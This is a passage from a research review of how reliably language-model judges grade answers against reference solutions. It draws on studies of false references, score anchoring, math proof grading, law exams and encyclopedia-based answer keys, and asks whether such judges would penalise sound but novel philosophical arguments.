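Most of the thirteen judges had large gaps. The gaps were widest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. The table gives percentages for five judges in this condition. The two limits for GPT-5 follow from its overall accuracy.

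| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, false references | False answers accepted when they matched the false reference | True answers accepted although the false reference contradicted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
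| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | at least 90.6 | at most 9.4 |

The last two columns show that judges with similar accuracy can behave quite differently. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds. It seems to have required an answer to be true and to match the reference, which was impossible when the reference was false. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted most answers of both kinds, as if either condition were enough. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference.

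GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any dataset, while GPT-4o's reached 48.7. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because larger models in the same family sometimes had wider gaps than smaller ones. Training a model to reason before answering may explain part of it. On SciQ, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 49.3 points, and the reasoning version had a gap of 13.8.

The random references were often absurd, whereas a faulty philosophical reference is more likely to be plausible. Lee and colleagues also tested plausible errors written by GPT-5, such as the claim that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Judges followed these more readily than the random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap fell to 22.0 points, and it accepted only 6.3% of the true answers that the reference contradicted. Qwen-2.5-72B still accepted 59.2%.

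Further tests indicate that the cause is a conflict with what the judge learned in training. When a judge's own answer to a question differed from the dataset's, the researchers made the judge's answer the reference, and the gap almost disappeared. The judges could therefore apply a substituted reference when they agreed with it. The gap was wider when the false reference named a famous person instead of an obscure one, and wider for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. In both cases the judge has probably seen more text that conflicts with the reference.

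Changes to the prompt helped only partly. With GPT-4o as the judge, Lee and colleagues measured these gaps on SciQ, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Random false references | Plausible false references |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Given examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Asked to reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 |
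| Majority vote over several rounds of reasoning | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the judge follow plausible errors in the reference more often and absurd ones less often. The researchers read 50 cases in which the judge had followed an absurd reference without reasoning but rejected it with reasoning. In every case the judge used outside knowledge. In one, the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge noted that the right answer was Shere Khan and marked "Bing Russell" wrong.

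### Could the judge's knowledge rescue a novel argument?

The behaviour Lee and colleagues count as a failure could be useful when a reference is wrong or incomplete. A judge that accepts "John Hurt" despite a false reference has marked a correct answer as correct. Similarly, a judge might recognise that B's argument about the experience machine is sound and score it highly even though the reference lacks it.

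The rescue rates in the table probably overstate how often this would happen in philosophy. The judge could have learned John Hurt's role from many texts, but to score B it has to decide whether people's doubts about Nozick's set-up weaken the inference from their refusals. The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that a judge can do this reliably only if it could have answered the question well itself. A judge could also recognise that an argument is new without being able to tell whether it is sound.

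The judge's own knowledge may also favour the standard argument. Language models learn from what people have written, and much more has been written in favour of Nozick's conclusion than about the survey respondents who rejected part of his set-up. Weijers's long list of scholars on Nozick's side is one sign of this. The developer's reference probably draws on the same literature, so if it overstates the case against hedonism, the judge's knowledge may well reinforce the error instead of correcting it. A judge that behaved like GPT-4o in the table, accepting only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge, would be especially likely to penalise B.

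This is an inference from experiments on names and scientific terms. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, and B does not contradict a known fact. The inference may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the literature a model was trained on also contains criticisms of the experience machine that a one-paragraph reference omits. A judge might give B credit because its training data included similar objections, but this would do little for an argument that nobody has published.

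Suppose a developer learned of this problem and rewrote the reference to include B's argument. A judge like GPT-5 would probably follow the new reference. A judge that relied more on its own knowledge might still give B a low score if it found the argument unconvincing. Strict adherence to the reference makes an omission easier to fix once someone notices it, but gives less protection against omissions nobody has noticed. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on conflicts between the reference and their own knowledge so that they treat the reference as authoritative. This makes sense for factual questions with a reliable answer key, but for philosophical essays it would remove one of the few ways a sound argument outside the reference could still earn a high score.

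### The pull of a number

Some prompts also include a score for the reference, for instance to show the judge what a 5 out of 5 answer looks like. The judge gets information about the question from the reference's text and about the scale from its score, and either can change the result.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports how the mark attached to a reference answer affected five judges' scores on about 4,800 responses. The datasets already had reference answers worth 5. For weaker references, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produce answers deserving each score from 1 to 4, with one model writing and the other checking. The judges scored every response with and without a reference. A reference marked 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset, and brought them closer to human scores than references with lower marks did. When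 the reference was marked between 1 and 4, scores moved towards that mark, most clearly in three of the judges.

This experiment can't show how much of that effect came from the reference's score. A reference marked 2 was also a poor answer, so a judge might have given a response a low score because it resembled that answer.

The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues avoids this problem because it contained no reference answer. Instead, a note gave a text's supposed earlier score. The size of that score sometimes made little difference. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 without the note and 4.36 with it, and the result was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Merely describing the text as a revision lowered the average to 4.80, so the number can't account for the whole drop. The note also mentioned which attempt this was. Across all eight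 judges, the average effect was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points) than for answers to factual questions (0.34).

The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. One prompt required the judge to reason step by step, and another warned it to disregard earlier scores. The note lowered the score by 0.43 points under the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the judge from giving higher scores when the earlier score was higher, but the note still lowered the average.

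The same warning worked better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns into three categories. A false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was present. Because the warning worked on only one of the two tasks, it is safer to leave earlier verdicts on a response out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues also recommend.

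Showing a judge a scored response to a different question can improve its accuracy. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judges choose the best of four responses by scoring each one. Accuracy rose from 71.7% without an example to 72.4% with a good response as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as a good one from the same category, which suggests that the example helped the judge use the scale. The benefit nearly vanished when the researchers averaged eight scores for each response, which gave 81.5% accuracy without an example and 81.7% with one.

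For an essay question, an example from another topic could therefore show the judge how to use the scale without favouring any answer to the question. A full-mark reference on the same question also presents one argument as what full marks look like. Adding such a reference improved overall agreement with human scores, but an overall correlation doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the judge's scores for responses that made a different argument and received full marks from people.

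## How often sound answers that differ from the reference are rejected

To measure false rejections, researchers must be able to tell that a response is sound without comparing it to the reference. In mathematics, a competent reader can check a proof line by line. Law allows a weaker check, because an examiner can often recognize a defensible solution even if they would have decided the case differently. But many of the available figures come from short final answers in mathematics, where a correct response can usually differ from the reference only in how it is written.

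### Correct final answers in mathematics

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that developers often use in reinforcement learning. They had a small model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept about 226,000 answers that the checker had marked wrong. They counted a rejection as false if two language models both judged the answer equivalent to the stored one. About 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were false by this test. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one.

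Although 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, the checker rejected a much smaller share of all correct answers. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the checker accepted roughly 775,000 at most. That suggests it rejected about 10% of correct answers or somewhat more, depending on how many answers Xu and colleagues had already discarded for bad formatting. This is close to the rate for a rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

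The most common cause was ordinary language in the stored answer or the response, which the checker could not interpret. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation, such as when one answer is an interval and the other an inequality. An answer counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the stored one, so the audit measured how often a checker fails to recognise the same answer in another form. It did not measure how a checker or judge treats a different line of thought.

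The false rejections still affected training. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts at about half of the problems, while the language models rejected all eight at only 35%. Under GRPO, the models learn nothing from a problem if all eight attempts receive the same reward. By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct attempt at about half of the problems.

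Xu and colleagues then added TinyV, a small language model that re-examines the answers the checker rejects. This raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46, so false rejections can harm training even when they have nothing to do with the reasoning. But the gain doesn't show how much a similar repair would help with philosophical essays, because TinyV restores credit to answers that are already equivalent to the reference, and response B in the experience-machine example would not be equivalent to the paragraph on Nozick however it was worded.

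Language-model judges sometimes react to the reasoning as well as the answer. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by three small judges, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, were false acceptances. On competition mathematics, however, the judges occasionally rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation, even though algebra software could confirm the answers.

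### Grading proofs with and without a reference

A proof resembles a philosophical argument more than a final answer does, because the grader has to follow the reasoning and several different proofs can establish the same theorem. Unlike most philosophical arguments, an unusual proof can be shown to be valid.

For example, one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad depends on the fact that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and distinct. The reference solution proves this fact using either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs, and the marking scheme awards two points for either proof. The other five points are for particular steps leading up to it. A contestant who solved the problem without those steps would get the five points only if the grader were willing to depart from the scheme.

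This problem comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, in which Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset to test judges. They took 145 problems from six competitions and had each of three models write a proof for every problem. Experts with experience of the Putnam competition or national olympiads graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts used the reference solutions and marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had derived from them, with instructions to credit valid alternatives.

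Six judge models graded the same proofs with no context, with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. The table gives each judge's average distance from the experts' scores in points. The number in brackets is the average signed difference, positive if the judge was more generous than the experts and negative if it was stricter.

| Judge | No context | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
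|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

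Without context, every judge graded too generously. Providing the reference solution reduced this generosity, though less than providing the marking scheme did. Only o3 and GPT-5 were noticeably stricter than the experts, and only when they had the marking scheme alone. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised the average score from all six judges. The full solution may have helped them see that a proof met the scheme's requirements, although Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

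The reference solution and marking scheme helped o3 recognise good proofs as well as bad ones. Without them, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2. On proofs scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with them than without.

Ma and colleagues argue that a judge without context struggles to tell how much progress a proof has made. Without context, o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that judges are least reliable on questions they would have got wrong. On one Putnam problem, o3 without context called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With context, it found that a central inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the judge differed most, and 80% of them combined a sophisticated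 presentation with fundamental logical errors.

Their final judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five gradings by o3 with both kinds of context. It gave 10.8% of the proofs at least two points too many and 12.2% at least two points too few. The researchers read 50 proofs with large grading errors to find the causes. ProofGrader gave too few points when a proof began with a failed attempt before reaching a correct argument, when it subtracted points twice for one flaw, and when it required justification for trivial steps. The researchers did not list unfamiliar approaches among the common causes. Some proofs that received too many points had sections and lemmas that closely followed the marking scheme, although their central claim was false. These resemble response C in the experience-machine example.

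ProofGrader was also useful for choosing between proofs. From 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, it selected proofs that averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible selection and 2.48 for a judge that only marked proofs correct or incorrect. These results are evidence against the simple view that references make judges mark down good work.

### What the ProofGrader results leave open

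These results don't rule out a novelty penalty, because Ma and colleagues don't report separate scores for proofs that depart from the reference solution. If most of the strong proofs followed it, o3 could have raised its scores for those and lowered them for the unusual ones while still showing an average gain of 0.8 points.

The experts graded with the reference solution and the marking scheme in front of them, so their scores also depended partly on the reference. They were told to credit alternatives, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

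In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new marking scheme, which Gemini had produced with the same prompt as the original. The average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points, and the share of scores within one point of the experts' fell from 76.5% to 70.0%. A scheme written by o3 had a similar effect. This suggests that some of the judge's apparent accuracy came from using the same scheme as the human graders. o3's average score rose slightly under the new schemes, so they did not make it stricter overall and must have raised some proofs' scores and lowered others'.

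The experts also noticed that the generated schemes usually gave partial credit for steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official scheme instead gave partial credit for the strength of the bound proved. A contestant who proved a useful but weaker bound by another method would earn points under the official scheme but might earn none under the generated one. A grader who checked a complete proof by that method could still give it a 7.

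This difference matters for philosophy because an essay is rarely complete in the way a proof is. A judge can't verify that B has settled whether the experience machine refutes hedonism, so it has to decide how much B's argument contributes. That is more like awarding partial credit, where the experts saw the schemes favour one route. *RefGrader* (2025) describes a related difficulty, in which a judge that can solve a problem one way may be unable to give fair partial credit to an attempt that uses another.

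Some newer tests can't be used to measure this rate. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made their test proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions. This gives them close control over each proof's errors, but it leaves out valid proofs that take a different route.

### University proofs with full credit for other routes

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) asked 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. They told the experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different valid path from the reference solution. Two experts graded the proofs for each problem where possible, and a third resolved disagreements. Seven judge models then graded the proofs using a rubric for each problem. A score of 0.9 or more out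 of 1 counted as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, at 72.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. When the judges disagreed with the experts, they were usually more lenient, as in the tests of judges without references. But they also rejected some proofs that the experts had passed.

Each judge graded the proofs once with the expert rubric, which allowed standard advanced theorems, and once with the course rubric, which penalised advanced methods that the proof had not derived. Comparing the judges' grades under the two rubrics gives some idea of how narrowing the permitted methods affects the grading of the same proofs. The experts graded only with the expert rubric. The two figures marked "about" follow from the judges' overall pass rates.

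| Judge | Proofs passed by experts that the judge rejected: expert rubric | Course rubric | Proofs failed by experts that the judge accepted: expert rubric | Course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.3% | 16.1% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 9% | 11.0% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 2.5% | 3.4% | 74.8% | 72.1% |

The narrower rubric increased rejections of sound proofs by about one to four percentage points. The judges also accepted fewer flawed proofs, so part of the increase may reflect greater general strictness. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was nearly the same with the expert rubric (0.69) and the course rubric (0.67). Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely follow their own sense of mathematical correctness and give little weight to added restrictions. If the same is true of philosophy, a judge might often ignore a rubric's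 requirement to give the standard argument. But this would help B only if the judge's own sense of a good argument favoured B.

These overall rates don't show how often judges rejected sound but unusual proofs. If such proofs are rare, a judge can reject most of them and still have a low overall rate of false rejections. Suppose 5% of the sound proofs take a non-standard route, and a judge rejects 60% of those but only 6% of the others. Its overall rate would be 8.7%, about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro's.

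Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 rejected valid proofs because it failed to generalise beyond standard templates. They don't sort the rejected proofs by approach, so this remains a conjecture. In complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 below the experts on average, they suggest instead that the experts accepted proofs that left routine steps implicit, while DeepSeek-V3 required those steps to be written out. They also acknowledge that their expert grades may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

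Other grading experiments confirm that some apparent false rejections are disputes about standards. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a rule that accepted a proof only if three gradings all passed it. Of 1,000 proofs, this rule rejected 76 that a human grader had passed and accepted 45 that the human had failed. A stronger model regraded 15 of the disputed rejections without seeing the earlier scores and agreed with the judges on 8. One disputed question was whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. What an author may take for granted is at least as unsettled in philosophy.

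### When a sound answer contradicts the expected one

In nearly all of these tests, a valid proof and the reference agree on what is true, whereas B disagrees with its reference. An accidental case in QEDBench is closer to B's situation. One problem was to prove that two conditions are together equivalent to a network having only one minimum spanning tree, meaning a unique cheapest way to connect all its points. One direction of the equivalence is false, and some models gave a valid counterexample.

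DeepSeek-V3 described the counterexample as mathematically accurate but scored the response 0.75, below the pass mark, because the problem called for a proof. Gemini 3.0 Pro also recognized that the response was right but lowered its score to 0.9, explaining that the prompt had probably called for a proof of the equivalence.

The reverse also happened on a problem that asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. The experts gave 0 to a response that "proved" it with an invented property, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.9 to a response to the same problem. These cases show that a judge can penalise a response for contradicting the expected conclusion even after recognising that the response is correct. Gonzalez and colleagues chose them to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such failures are.

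*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which judges graded structured physics answers with no reference solution, with a correct one, and with a deliberately false one. Their average error was between about 4% and 12% of the available marks with no solution or a correct one, and between 29% and 60% with the false one. Judges gave many correct answers almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

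The false solution harmed the judges' rankings less than their marks. For example, the correlation between Gemini's ranking of the answers and the human ranking fell from 0.845 without a solution to 0.744 with the false solution. Under GRPO, errors that lower all the scores in a group by the same amount would do little harm. But B would still be at a disadvantage, because A agrees with the reference and would not lose the same marks.

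### Law exams and defensible alternatives

In law, competent people can reach different conclusions from the same facts. German law students write case solutions, which apply statutes to a set of facts step by step. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, explains that German courts give candidates an "answer latitude", which means an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently with weighty reasons. The examiner may still give such a solution fewer points if its arguments are weaker.

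Treating the model solution as the only right answer would break this rule. Nagl says a single reference answer "fixes one path" and rates judges that rely on one as failing to allow for defensible alternatives.

Points can be hard to award fairly even when the examiner accepts the candidate's conclusion. Suppose one question is worth four points, and a follow-up worth six arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate who makes a good case for "no" has no reason to discuss the follow-up, and so can earn at most four points out of ten. Rescaling four out of four to full marks isn't obviously fair either, since the candidate has done less work than others. Nagl says the examiner must define a separate path with comparable opportunities to earn points.

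The two points for the standard reply in the experience machine rubric raise the same problem. In B's argument, many of the refusals are poor evidence, so there is less need to explain what they show. Accepting B's conclusion would restore three of the five points it lost, but not the two for the standard reply.

The most relevant measurement in the review comes from *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of German case problems. A judge received an expert's reference solution and scored other solutions on ten general criteria, including the correctness of the result and the application of the law to the facts. On 45 solutions that three people each graded independently, the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human scores. According to Nagl's review, the judge disagreed with people most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from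 the reference solution's.

This is the best evidence here that a reference-based judge has particular trouble with sound alternatives in open-ended argument, but it is limited. The review doesn't report how large the disagreement on alternative paths was, and disagreement doesn't establish that the judge's scores were always too low. Human graders also disagree with one another. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment with 15 beginners' exams in which the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

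In a Thai bar-exam study in Nagl's review, three examiners disagreed about how to grade one answer on a point the grading rules left open. Of 26 language models that graded the answer, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. The candidate had not taken an alternative approach, but the result raises the possibility that a panel of many models would repeat a majority view instead of representing the range of reasonable ones.

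Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested with defensible alternative paths, and the review proposes such a test. An examiner would prepare two versions of a real answer. The first would follow a different defensible path and should keep its credit. The second would leave out a decisive reason and should lose credit. Grading both would show whether a judge can recognise a good departure from the reference or just tolerates any departure.

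Judges are strict in a different way on legal questions with a single official answer. *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of questions about statutes, compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human verdicts. False rejections made up 10.8% of all verdicts and false acceptances 0.9%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific. Like the mathematics answers in TinyV's audit, they can't show how a judge treats a different argument.

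### What carries over to philosophy

Judges probably over-credit polished responses that cover the expected points in philosophy as well as in mathematics. Nothing about this tendency is specific to mathematics, and an invalid inference in an essay may be harder to notice than a false inequality. A reference should also help a philosophy judge catch some errors, such as a wrong account of Nozick's experience machine or of hedonism.

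The reference paragraph on Nozick is less likely to help the judge assess an unfamiliar argument. A mathematical reference makes clear what a proof has to establish, so a judge can check whether any proof establishes it, whatever method it uses. The Nozick paragraph gives a conclusion and one reason for it, but no standard for deciding whether doubts about the survey responses matter more than the intuition that reality is valuable.

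Law is closer to philosophy because the conclusion itself is open to dispute. But a law examiner can consult statutes and earlier decisions to decide whether an unusual solution is defensible, and a candidate can challenge the result in court. Philosophy has no comparable authority. Cooper and colleagues think expert raters can often agree on the quality of arguments, which would make them a partial substitute.

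None of these rejection rates applies directly to B. They describe answers with known solutions, valid proofs of any kind, or legal questions with official answers, and none separates out sound arguments that the reference omitted. The proof results make a general bias against good work in B less plausible, but BenGER and the spanning-tree problem give reason to expect wrongful rejections when a good response takes a different approach from the reference or reaches a different conclusion.

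## Encyclopedia entries as the answer key

Encyclopedias restrict what their contributors may include and deliberately exclude new arguments. An entry is still an obvious choice of reference for a philosophical question, because a specialist writes it, editors review it, and it covers the main arguments in one place. It is also much fuller than the one-paragraph reference on Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the experience machine even cites the Weijers survey, so response B might match something in it.

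### What encyclopedias leave out

Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, editors may not add facts or ideas that no reliable source has published. They also may not draw new conclusions from published premises. An editor who finds A in one source and B in another may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the same topic. One example in the policy is a sentence stating that the United Nations aims to maintain peace, but that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Both halves may have good sources, but together they imply that the UN has failed, and an editor needs a reliable source for that inference too.

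Much good philosophy consists of inferences like this. Suppose one source reports that most people would refuse to enter the experience machine, and another reports that many of them doubted the set-up. A Wikipedia editor couldn't add the conclusion that the refusals are weaker evidence than they look until someone else had published it. The policy also quotes Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, who wrote that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia "whether it's true or not".

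The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* call for neutral surveys in which the balance of discussion reflects the balance in the literature. Authors may not use an entry to raise or answer objections that nobody has published, but they may present "potential objections and responses" if the entry stays neutral or reflects the weight of scholarly opinion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines for Authors* rule out defending an original thesis and describe an article's purpose as presenting information "accepted by colleagues working in the subject area".

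Even a published argument may be left out of an entry. Stanford entries average 12,000 words and concentrate on the most important works. Authors are supposed to update them every four or five years without making them longer, which can mean cutting discussions that are no longer central. An argument may therefore be missing because nobody has thought of it, because it appeared after the last revision, or because the author considered it minor, and none of these reasons has much to do with whether it is sound.

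These rules make sense for an encyclopedia, whose readers mostly want to know what a field has worked out so far. But an answer key made from an entry can, with few exceptions, contain only arguments that someone has published and someone else has judged notable.

### A benchmark made from Stanford entries

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, made an answer key from three entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entries cover consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, deontology, which judges them by duties and rights, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted arguments from the entries and rewrote each one as explicit premises and a conclusion. Expert reviewers then removed about a third of the arguments because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises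 didn't support the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial given the premises.

The sample prompts use an argument about the experience machine. It has three premises:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees the most pleasure and no pain.
2. It is not irrational to refuse.
3. Refusing is rational because things like real friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable apart from the pleasure they produce.

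The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

Each argument yields up to two questions. In a forward question, the model receives the source passage and the premises and has to recover the conclusion. In a backward question, it receives the passage and the conclusion and has to recover the premises. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares each claim in the response with each claim in the key and decides which ones match. A program computes three numbers from the matches:

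$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{response claims that match the key}}{\text{all claims in the response}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{key claims that the response matches}}{\text{all claims in the key}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model answers the backward question about the experience machine with four premises, two of which match two of the three in the key. Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 0.57. Without the two unmatched premises, its precision would be 1 and its F1 would be 0.80.

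Kierans and colleagues tested twelve models three times each, and the average F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. Models scored about 0.08 higher on recovering premises than on recovering conclusions. Scores were similar whether the models saw one paragraph of the entry or all of it. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, with a kappa of 0.52, so small differences between models mean little.

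### Why correct answers lost points

The researchers considered whether models were refusing to engage with theories they had been trained to resist. They read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found that it stayed on the task, even when the argument was an objection to virtue ethics. They found three other causes of lost points.

The key for a forward question contains one conclusion, but models often listed three to six. If one of k conclusions matches, recall is 1, precision is 1/k, and F1 is 2/(k + 1). A model that found the right conclusion every time would therefore score 0.50 if it always listed three and 0.40 if it always listed four. These are close to the scores Kierans and colleagues reported.

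Models also split conclusions in two. In an argument from the consequentialism entry, the conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. Models often gave one conclusion about deception and another about promises. The judge matched neither half to the key, so the response scored zero even though the two halves together were equivalent to it.

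In other cases, a model's conclusion was more general than the one in the key. For example, it might conclude from the same argument that an act can be wrong without making anyone feel worse. This follows from the premises, but the key's conclusion is specifically about deception and promises.

Kierans and colleagues then tried different instructions with five newer models. On backward questions, telling the model how many premises to give raised the F1 of four models by 0.14 to 0.18. On forward questions, asking for only the most likely conclusion gave mixed results. When the response and the key each contain one conclusion, F1 is the share of questions where the two match. That share was 0.67 for GPT-5.1 and 0.20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

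Under its best format, each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores are optimistic because the researchers picked each model's format after seeing the results. In a fairer comparison, they gave all five models the same improved instructions, which raised the mean score from 0.51 to 0.58.

None of these instructions mentioned ethics, yet some changed the scores by more than 0.1. Anyone measuring the novelty penalty with a key like this would therefore have to match the arguments on number of claims and level of generality, as well as length and style.

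### Memory or inference?

In another experiment, Kierans and colleagues removed the source passage from the forward questions and left the premises. Scores barely fell for any model and rose considerably for some. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27, depending on what else the prompt contained. GPT-5.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68 when the prompt named the theory, while the two Claude models' scores changed little. The researchers conclude that models can reconstruct these well-known arguments from their training, and that the passage sometimes distracts them by suggesting extra claims.

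That is plausible, but the models still had the premises. Someone who had never heard of Nozick could read the three premises about the experience machine and work out that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value, so the result doesn't separate memory from inference. Removing the passage from backward questions would be a better test of memory, because many sets of premises can support the same conclusion and the model would have to produce the ones in the entry. Another option is to use arguments published after the models were trained.

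If models do remember the arguments, a reward based on this key would mostly encourage a policy to repeat what it already knows.

### If the key became a reward

The benchmark asks models to recover an argument from a text. A new argument would answer a different question and deserve a low score, so the benchmark isn't evidence of a novelty penalty. Kierans and colleagues also point out that reconstructing arguments well doesn't show that a model can apply a moral theory to a new case.

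The same key would cause problems if a developer used it to reward essays for philosophical quality. Suppose the question is again "Does Nozick's experience machine refute hedonism?" and the key consists of the three premises above. Each response makes four claims, and the judge accepts "contact with reality is good in itself" as a match for the third premise.

A gives all three premises and adds that other explanations of the refusals could weaken the inference. C also gives all three and adds that hedonism must be false because most reasonable people value reality. B states the first premise to explain Nozick's argument and makes three other claims: refusals count only if people judge the case as described, many people didn't, and the headline figure therefore overstates the support for Nozick's conclusion.

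| Response | Claims matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A's sensible caveat and C's invalid inference lower their scores by the same amount, because each is one claim that the key lacks. On the ten-point rubric, C lost points for its reasoning, but here training would make A and C more likely by the same amount and B less likely.

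Even a response that reaches the key's conclusion can lose most of the points. In the argument about deception, the key's premises are that false belief is bad in itself, that deception and broken promises cause false beliefs, and that causing something bad in itself is wrong unless other factors override it. A consequentialist could argue instead that deception is wrong because it takes away people's freedom to decide for themselves. The same Stanford passage mentions freedom as something many consequentialists value. But only the last of the key's premises would appear in this argument, so a three-premise version would have an F1 of 0.33.

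The researchers define moral reasoning more broadly than they score it. In *Position* (2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues describe the task as producing a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from a theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A valid derivation that nobody had written down before would meet this definition. In their report on the benchmark, they acknowledge that overlap with an answer key can't measure whether an inference is valid, and suggest looking for better measures.

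They also warn that the key may contain only the arguments that one particular model would extract from an entry. The human review removed bad arguments but didn't add missing ones, so a response could lose points for making an argument that the Stanford entry contains. They propose extracting arguments with several models or having experts write them. Either would make the key fuller, but the key would still lack any argument nobody had thought of when it was made.

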